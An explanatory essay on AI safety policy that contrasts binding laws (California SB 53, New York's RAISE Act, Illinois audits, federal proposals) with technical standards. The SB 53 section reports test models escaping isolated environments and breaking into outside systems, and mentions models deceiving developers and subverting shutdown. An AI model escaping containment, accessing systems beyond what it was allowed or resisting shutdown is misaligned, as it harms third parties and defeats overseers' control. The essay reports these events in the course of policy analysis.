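# Law or Technical Standards: How Debates over AI Safety Policy Divide

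## What legal and technical answers to AI safety are

AI safety policy covers the rules, tests and working practices that governments, companies and professional bodies use to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the argument concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Many people agree that these models can be dangerous but disagree about the remedy. Some want laws that bind the developers. Others have more confidence in better engineering and in agreed methods for building and testing models. Still others would punish harmful uses or let victims sue, instead of regulating the models.

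State lawmakers in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. The press calls all of them "AI legislation", though they cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased hiring software and rogue AI. The debate over law and technical standards is sharpest over what US bills call *catastrophic risk*, meaning a risk of mass casualties (typically more than 50 or 100 people) or of more than $1 billion in damage.

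### What each kind of instrument does

A legal instrument imposes a duty, names someone to enforce it and attaches a penalty. For example, California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That figure is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, and each law sets its own. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a *safety framework*, a document saying how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model reaches set danger levels. They must also follow it or face civil penalties, according to the text that the policy database AGORA published as *California SB 53* (2025).

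Other legal duties are much vaguer. A *duty of care* is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. *Liability* is the obligation to pay for harm one has caused.

A technical instrument specifies a design, a test or a process. A *technical standard* is a published, agreed way of building, testing or managing something, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Standards bodies*, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, bring experts together to draft and vote on standards. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) distinguish standards about the technology itself, such as the specification for a USB-C connector, from management standards, which describe how an organisation should run something, such as its information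 security. ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology have issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, mostly on management and terminology. Technical answers also include engineering methods that have not been standardised, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

The word "standard" causes confusion because it has a different meaning in law. Mueller and Yoo point out that lawyers call an open-ended requirement a "standard" ("do not drive unreasonably fast") and an exact one a "rule" ("do not go over 60"). A technical standard is closer to the lawyer's rule.

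### Who decides, how anyone checks, and what failure costs

People arguing over law and technical standards tend to mix up three questions that have separate answers: who decides what is safe enough, how to check whether a developer meets that requirement, and what happens to a developer that doesn't.

Legislators, regulators, standards bodies, developers and judges can all decide what is safe enough. Mueller and Yoo regard detailed specifications for AI as inevitable, so for them one of the few open questions is who should write them. They favour private standards bodies. The usual worry about such bodies is *capture*, meaning control of a rule-making body by the firms it is meant to constrain, though lobbying can capture a public regulator too. In the United States, people also disagree about which government should decide, because federal law can override state law, which is called *preemption*.

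People often confuse evaluations with audits. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An *audit* is an outsider's check of whether a developer does what its framework or the law requires. A model can do well in every evaluation while its developer ignores parts of its own framework, and of the two, only an audit would reveal that. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that some duties are easy to monitor, such as submitting a model for review. It is much harder to check whether a company's internal practice matches its public promises, so enforcement there relies on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. One proposal would have *independent verification organisations*, which are private bodies licensed by government, judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

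A developer that fails to meet a requirement may face no consequences, or it may lose customers, pay a fine or damages, or lose permission to operate. Curl and Rozenshtein draw on research into criminal deterrence to argue that the certainty of getting caught matters far more than the size of the penalty, so funding monitoring may do more good than raising fines.

Much of the supposed opposition between law and technical standards disappears once we separate the question of whether a rule is binding from the question of what it requires. SB 53 is a binding statute, but it leaves the central judgement to the developer, which defines its own danger thresholds, and the state punishes it for breaking its own commitments. A private technical standard can be much stricter about safety yet have no consequences for a company that ignores it.

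### How law makes use of technical standards

A statute can require a technical standard. If a legislature bans the release of frontier models that have not undergone a named test, the test gains the force of law, and developers must keep running it until someone amends the rule.

A statute can also reward a company for following a technical standard. The European Union does this through the *presumption of conformity*, under which the law presumes that a company that follows an officially cited standard meets the matching legal requirement. California's SB 53 does something similar on a smaller scale for incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rules or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document counts as complying with the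 state rules. If it then fails to follow the document, it breaks California law, so federal guidance that was optional becomes binding on the developers that choose it.

Even without a statute, a court can treat a technical standard as evidence. A company sued for negligence may point out that it followed a widely accepted standard. Mueller and Yoo call this evidence of reasonableness that does not settle the case.

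Law can also hold companies to their own claims. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive the public, and Mueller and Yoo suggest that government should pursue firms that claim to follow a standard but do not. SB 53 likewise forbids large developers from making materially false statements about complying with their own frameworks. It also requires them to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but does not require them to follow any.

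### One model, five instruments

A developer may discover after training a model that it is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In a similar case in April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A hospital's software supplier can use such a model to find and fix a flaw, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaw and break in, so much depends on who finds it first.

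| Instrument | Who decides what is safe enough | How anyone checks | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | The developer, in its published framework | Public reports, incident reports, whistleblowers | Civil penalties |
| Licence | A government agency | Review before training or release | No permission to proceed |
| Voluntary test standard | The body that writes the test | The developer or a willing tester runs it | Nothing in law |
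| Rule on uses | Legislators, one harmful act at a time | Police investigate attacks | Prosecution of the attacker |
| Liability suit | A court, after the harm | Evidence in the lawsuit | Damages |

**A licence** applies earliest. Curl and Rozenshtein describe proposals under which cloud providers would need government approval before hosting training runs above a compute threshold, much as aerospace and nuclear firms need approval. The agency would decide before anyone had measured the model's skill at hacking, so it would have to base its decision on the size of the run and the developer's precautions. If the licence were instead required for release, the agency could use test results and might allow release to defenders only.

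The United States has no such regime, and the present administration has disclaimed one. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, states that its section on model releases authorises no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the President signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring access by foreign nationals inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user until the government lifted the controls on June 30. The Internet Governance Project, in *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), called this exactly what the order had ruled out. This slightly overstates the case, because the disclaimer covers only the section on model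 releases and an export control is not a general permit system. Still, for those 18 days Anthropic was in much the same position as a company whose licence the state had withdrawn.

**A voluntary test** comes in the weeks before release. Under the executive order, the National Security Agency's director decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. This could be valuable for the flaw-finding model because it gives defenders a head start. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service noted that a major developer can decline, the criteria can be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short. Similar limits applied to the earlier agreements that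 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The institute houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

The administration finished the new framework by early August and kept it confidential. As of September, neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is hard to call a secret test a technical standard, because outside experts cannot criticise it, other developers cannot adopt it and injured parties cannot cite it in court. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* granted that nobody approves medicines or crash-tests cars by secret methods, but argued that there was not yet much to hide, since few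 people expect any test to certify a model as "safe".

**A disclosure law** applies when a model is released. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part, no later than deployment. Giving the model to selected partners for their own use appears to count as deployment, so the developer could not wait for the general launch. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the reasoning as beginning with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation.

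SB 53 does not fit this model well, however. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, but it covers hacking only when an AI model conducts a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who learns of a flaw from the AI model and then runs the attack personally seems to fall outside the clause, however great the damage. Publication does not stop a release either. The developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

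**A rule on uses** applies to people who misuse AI and places no duties on the developer. The executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases under existing criminal statutes against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The main attraction of this approach is that defenders can keep using the model freely. It works less well against attackers who are anonymous or abroad, and Curl and Rozenshtein think controls on chips or cloud computing become more useful in such cases.

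**A liability suit** comes last. If an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital network and patients are harmed, their lawyers might blame the developer for giving access too freely, the software vendor for the flaw, or the hospital for not installing a patch. One principle of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, places responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein note that for deliberate misuse this may be the user, which would leave the victims seeking damages from a criminal. The prospect of damages can still make developers more careful beforehand, but the injured bear their losses until they are compensated.

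### Other divisions among the same people

"Legal" and "technical" are labels for analysis. Few people hold either position in pure form, and lawyers and computer scientists are on every side. Mueller and Yoo made their case for private technical standards in a law journal. Dobbe (2025), from a research lab that studies AI systems, argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that safety is a property of whole systems, including their people and institutions, and cannot be built into a model alone.

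The best-known attempt to explain the divide by culture is Rinehart (2024), *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, which contrasts Washington's focus on statutes and litigation with San Francisco's focus on safety, risk and *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Rinehart, who is sceptical of AI regulation, spoke with about a dozen people from the safety movement and found only one who knew of the free-speech objections to regulating AI, though this is a small sample. His own example also doesn't fit this contrast neatly, because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is on the technical side, backed the bill he criticises, California's SB 1047.

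Expectations about the pace of progress probably explain more. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion by how fast AI will advance and whether humans can control it. On the "dominance" view, superintelligence (AI far beyond the ablest humans) may arrive within years, and whoever controls it first will overpower everyone else. On the "extinction" view, it may arrive just as soon, but nobody will keep control of it. On the "replacement" view, progress is slower, and AI takes over many human tasks without overturning economies or states. Someone who holds the replacement view is likely to see the flaw-finding model as one more security tool. Someone who expects extinction may see it as an early warning and want binding limits now, while a believer in dominance will want the government to have the model before China does.

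People also disagree about whether to focus on present or future harms. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and critics replied that the letter focused on speculative dangers while the industry was already harming people. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* adds a faction driven by business and national security. In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch criticises legal scholars for often not saying whether they mean existing systems or hypothetical ones. He also rejects the common assumption that safety must reduce innovation, and favours narrow duties such as good documentation, which he thinks improve safety a lot with little burden.

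The Internet Governance Project describes a conflict between fear of catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, and the race with China, which is a reason to speed up. It finds that many leading players are trying to believe both. The race argument does not reliably lead to less law either, since the June export controls were as binding as anything a safety campaigner had obtained in the United States.

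*Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does draw a division that matches the legal one, between people worried about AI who want to build superintelligence carefully and those who oppose racing towards it. According to the post, the first camp tends to prefer self-regulation and voluntary commitments over binding rules like those for medicines. Its writer, who sides with the second camp, had offered the chief executives of the US frontier companies the chance to sign a 2025 statement on superintelligence, but none did. An employee of one leading company reportedly said that only fear for his career kept him from signing.

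## The case for binding legal duties on AI developers

Supporters of binding duties argue that a developer collects the revenue from a new model but would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $20 billion releases a model that contributes to $100 billion of damage. Courts can take everything the company owns and still leave $80 billion of losses with the victims, their insurers and the public. The owners lose $20 billion whether the damage comes to $20 billion or $100 billion, so they have no financial reason to guard against the larger disaster more carefully than the smaller one. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made a similar argument when he signed his state's AI safety law in July 2026, saying that lawmakers could agree on guardrails or let a few actors "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

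Competition also discourages caution, even among managers who believe in it. A developer that spends two more months testing a model gives its rivals two months to win its customers. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said much the same about other countries, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A law that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of being careful first, at least within one country.

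Both men's conditions extend beyond the US, though, and Congress cannot bind Chinese firms. Amodei addressed this problem in a later essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* summarises the essay as calling for tighter export controls on chips and a deal with China. The deal would require tests of models before release and limit the speed of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to automate AI development. So the competition argument is strong for domestic rivals but depends on diplomacy for foreign ones.

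Supporters also argue that only the state can compel a company to disclose information or stop a release. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, according to AGORA's text of SB 53. The state can also override confidentiality clauses that forbid engineers to speak to the authorities, whereas a technical standard can only recommend that companies let them speak.

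### Building capacity before the emergency

Some supporters care less about what a first law requires than about who learns to run it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, serious regulation may be necessary.
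3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do that work, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and is the only body that can realistically take on high-stakes security projects.
4. Nobody can build the necessary institutions and expertise in days, or even months.
5. The federal government should therefore start building them now.

The first step of the argument requires only a serious possibility, so a sceptic who puts the chance at one in ten can still accept the conclusion. An unnecessary agency would waste some money, but without a needed one, officials have to improvise. Bullock's example is the June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. He objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise, used export powers that nobody had designed for AI models, and gave the company no due process, though he does not say whether the order was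 wise.

Step three depends on *rulemaking*, an agency's power to write detailed binding regulations under a broad statute. Bullock supports the federal parts of the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, but opposes the draft as written because it would override too many state laws. The federal parts would give CAISI $100 million a year and make it a regulator. The Commerce Department could then set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which no state agency has the experience to do as well.

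Winter and Bullock (2026) also make this argument in *Radical Optionality*, but they want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building capacity. They reject the assumption that safer development must be slower, and argue that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Bullock places this position between "permissionless innovation", in which government would only enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards, and a precautionary approach, in which developers would have to prove their systems safe before proceeding.

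The argument's conclusion does not by itself justify binding duties, because Congress could hire experts and pay for voluntary testing without imposing anything on developers. The best reply is that an agency learns to regulate by regulating, and that officials who have never read a bad safety framework, or argued with a company's lawyers about one, will not be ready when they need to be.

Weak government is an argument against the plan as well as for it. Persuasion's *We Need an AI Regulator* describes US capacity in this area as "woefully deficient" and warns that the usual remedy, handing the work to private firms, could lead to capture by the largest of them. Bullock concedes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, so a new regime might begin badly. He thinks the legal powers would still be worth having for an administration that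 wanted to use them. That is true, but an administration could also use them to punish a company it disliked, and commentators were already speculating about the government's motives in June.

### Seven kinds of duty, from mildest to strictest

| Form of duty | Example | What the developer must do | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
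| Disclosure to a dedicated office | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports in 72 hours and a registration statement | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for the statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day without a statement |
| Mandatory audit | Illinois SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
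| Duty of care with power to block | US Senate draft, September 2026 | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government, with a challenge in federal court | Blocked release |
| Emergency stop order | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Cut off access on the government's order | Commerce Department | Penalties under export law |
| Approval before release | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, once its pause ends | Obtain federal approval before deployment | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases |
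| Prohibition | The same act | Never develop or deploy superintelligence | The same department | Dissolution of the company; up to 20 years in prison |

Only the laws in the first three rows have passed. All three share SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, and how the company secures its *model weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish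 the new version and justify the change.

The law also covers models that the public never sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This matters because a developer can use a model for its own coding and research long before releasing it. The office keeps the summaries confidential, so the public gets no direct benefit from them.

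SB 53's incident-reporting rules are narrow. In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems from test environments, and Meta acknowledged a similar one, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer is reportable without any injury, but only if it subverts the developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers would probably not have to report a breakout that hurt nobody unless it met the deception test. This was partly deliberate. An analysis from the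 California Legislature records that lawmakers narrowed certain categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

Employees may therefore be the more useful source of information. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. If a worker shows that such a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Bullock considers this kind of protection crucial because legal work on frontier models could still create a danger the government ought to know about.

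The penalties are modest. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage, and only the attorney general can sue to collect a penalty. The clause on civil penalties covers only large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if it fails to.

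The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was broader than California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed wide obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

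The remaining differences are mostly administrative. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lets an office within the Department of Financial Services write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares. Each must also file a statement every two years naming its contacts and, if privately held, everyone with a stake of 5% or more. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This resembles licensing, but the act does not expressly let the office reject a statement because the model is dangerous.

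Disclosure laws are weakest against a company that does the minimum. Bullock says Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a barebones framework that describes its practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. New York's office might use its rulemaking power to demand it, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

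### Audits in Illinois

A company that reports on itself can leave out embarrassing information. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to address this by requiring an outside audit. Audits will be required every year from January 2028. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state Senate gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other. A developer may pay its auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

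The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework, which is easier to judge than safety. The audit report has to describe whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. An auditor could therefore pass a company that followed a weak framework it had written. A report showing that a company had quietly stopped following its framework could also give the attorney general a reason to investigate.

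The quality of the auditors is a real worry. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, remarked in committee that nothing seemed to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming one. Lawmakers then amended the bill to clarify who qualifies, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Bullock also expects auditors to compete over who causes their clients the least trouble, because developers choose and pay them. He considers the audit clauses well designed but thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to supervise the market they create. The act gives no agency explicit power to make rules for that market.

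Other states have hesitated to require third-party audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. The final law dropped the requirement. New York's bill also lost its third-party audit requirement after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

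### A duty of care and the power to block a release

A duty of care would apply whatever a developer's own framework said, so a company could no longer protect itself by promising little.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters based its report on four sources, including two Senate aides and a lobbyist in the talks. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

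Courts would mostly apply the duty of care after something had gone wrong, whereas officials using the power to block would have to predict harm from tests and the developer's records. Such predictions are difficult, and a court reviewing the decision would face the same uncertainty with less technical help. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Without a requirement like this, the government would often have to base its decisions on the developer's own evidence.

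### Stop orders, approval and prohibition

An emergency stop order leaves developers free to release models but lets the government intervene when it sees a danger. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. CSIS reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept this requirement. At the federal level, the June order against Anthropic had much the same effect as an emergency stop order without any statute on AI safety. The SAFE AI Act, still an outline in November 2026, would provide for such orders by law.

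The main advantage of a stop order over a licence is that it places no burden on developers when nothing is wrong. But it works only if officials learn of a danger in time, so it depends on the incident reports and testing that milder laws require. It also works only on models the developer still controls, because an order cannot recover weights that people have already downloaded.

Requiring approval before release shifts the burden to the developer, which must first satisfy an agency, as a drug company does. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order to keep models with major security implications from release until they had been proven safe. The order that followed in June was voluntary. Critics usually object that an agency will be too cautious because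 it is blamed for disasters but not for delaying useful products. Supporters reply that some mistakes with frontier models may be impossible to undo.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence would be permanently illegal. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligent system. Companies that broke the ban would face legal action to dissolve them permanently, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".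 Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

How much the proposed ban would cover depends on its definition of superintelligence. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Frontier models already match people on many tasks, so this wording could arguably have covered products on sale in 2026. The sponsors' later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reproduced as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system either to exceed human performance "across most domains" or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

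The later wording reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some merit. The press release warns that models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI, and Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons or new AI. Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to remove those capabilities under supervision and to require destruction only of superintelligence. Even so, a developer would need to know before training whether a model would count as superintelligence, and the phrase "most domains" does not make that clear.

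### What the duties cost, and whom they cover

Critics of all these laws say they slow innovation and favour large companies already in the market. Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, documentation and audits, which burden small firms more than large ones. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, arguing that "onerous" regulation holds back American companies.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a dollar figure for compliance, but their thresholds allow a rough calculation. The full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose a company just above that threshold hires ten specialists at $400,000 each and pays $1 million for an audit, figures that are assumed and deliberately generous. The total of $5 million would be about 1% of its revenue. The same amount would equal the entire revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million a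 year, which is why California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The fines are smaller still. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, and a year without New York's registration statement would cost $365,000 plus any unpaid fees. Delay would cost much more. A company earning $500 million a year from a single model would lose about $25 million in an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's, five times the assumed yearly cost of compliance. The objection that safety law slows innovation therefore applies much more strongly to blocking powers and licences than to disclosure and audits.

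Separate state laws add some cost, though lawyers disagree about how to describe the result. Levi and colleagues call it a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes three states using the same core template. A developer that operates in all three can write one framework and meet the strictest deadline, so New York's 72 hours would in practice replace California's 15 days. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois, so few large developers could avoid these laws. But Illinois also requires an audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new obligation with no equivalent in the other two states. An advocate interviewed by WTTW News complained that such changes abandoned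 the plan for one shared framework.

CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The laws that passed may therefore cost companies little because they require what most companies already do, which also means they change little. Their value lies in stopping companies from abandoning their promises and in bringing laggards up to the same level, but xAI's framework suggests that the second effect has been weak so far.

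The thresholds also leave gaps. A developer that trains a capable model with less than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under these laws, however dangerous the model. One that exceeds the compute threshold but earns $400 million a year has only the lighter duties. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with how much damage its model could cause. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then need additional legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

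The European Union's thresholds are lower, and CSIS notes that its regulators can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. This covers some of the dangerous models that a threshold would miss, but a small developer cannot tell from the amount of computing it uses alone whether the heavier duties will apply. California chose more certainty for companies and accepted that it would miss some dangerous models.

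## The case for technical standards and engineering

Supporters of technical standards see compute thresholds as a typical result of legislators writing technical detail into law. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Less than four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computation. Some commentators concluded that the threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect. Mueller and Yoo use the episode to argue that private standards bodies should settle such details, because the people who write their standards are often building the technology.

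An ideal regulator would be democratically accountable, expert, quick and cheap to run, but these qualities conflict, since the consultations that make an agency accountable also make it slow. The economist Harold Demsetz warned against the "nirvana" fallacy of rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an ideal one. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare private standards with legislation as legislatures actually produce it. Critics who point out a flaw in standards bodies have to show that lawmakers do better on the same point. The comparison also has to use existing standards bodies, and Mueller and Yoo admit that several of those leave much to be desired.

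### Four comparisons with ordinary regulation

Mueller and Yoo begin with whether rules come from one authority or from many competing sources. Firms must follow a binding technical rule even when it is bad, and they have little reason to look for a better method until the regulator updates it. A voluntary standard has to attract users. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi was faster and had a longer range, so people used it instead, and Bluetooth came to be used in headphones and keyboards. Standards bodies compete too. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, became frustrated with how slowly the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, was moving, and founded the World Wide Web Consortium with other browser developers. Governments have done worse at setting standards.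 US officials once promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that gave law enforcement access to private communications, but abandoned it within a few years after a researcher exposed serious security flaws.

These examples show how people agree on compatibility, but customers have little reason to prefer a developer with a stricter safety standard. A laptop that cannot use Wi-Fi annoys its buyer at once, whereas a model that helps a stranger plan an attack works just as well for the customers who pay for it.

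A regulator could set a target and let firms decide how to meet it, as governments do with air pollution. Mueller and Yoo think this rarely works for AI, because its risks are too varied to reduce to simple measurements and a vague duty leaves small firms unsure how to comply. They are right about small firms, because a start-up without specialists can follow a detailed document much more easily than it can predict what a court will consider reasonable. But to write a safety test, a standards body needs the same measurements that the regulator lacks.

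Mueller and Yoo note that new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector, which few agencies can match. Knowledge of medical AI also helps little with self-driving cars, so a handful of generalists would not be enough. Engineers who build and run the systems see failures first and learn which fixes work. Expertise is probably the strongest of the four comparisons, though the engineers' employers also have a stake in what the standards require.

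Supporters of technical standards point out that agencies can take years to make a rule and tend to hear late about new developments. European officials spent more than a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would serve one purpose, then had to overhaul it after ChatGPT's release. The evidence on speed is mixed, however. California reused the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53 a year after the veto, so lawmakers evidently did not think DeepSeek had made the number useless, and the European standards meant to support the AI Act have also come late.

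A statute normally applies only in its own territory, while a company can follow an international standard everywhere and build one system instead of several. Mueller and Yoo concede that uniform laws would arguably be better, but they doubt that governments can agree on them. They cite the World Trade Organization's digital trade talks, which collapsed in 2023 after the United States abruptly withdrew.

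Industry groups make a more practical argument. At a Washington panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and against which standards. He suggested drawing on established bodies such as ISO, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His point applies to Illinois, where auditors will check each developer against a framework that the developer wrote. The advocates' aims have also broadened. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes policymakers in the US, the EU, the UK and Australia shifting their focus from harm towards productivity and innovation, while still managing risk.

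### How an AI standard is made and what it contains

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known AI standard. The members of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are national standards bodies, one for each country. A company that wants to influence a standard joins its national body, which can send the company's experts to SC 42, the joint AI committee. A working group drafts each standard, an editor manages the text, and the national bodies comment and vote on it.

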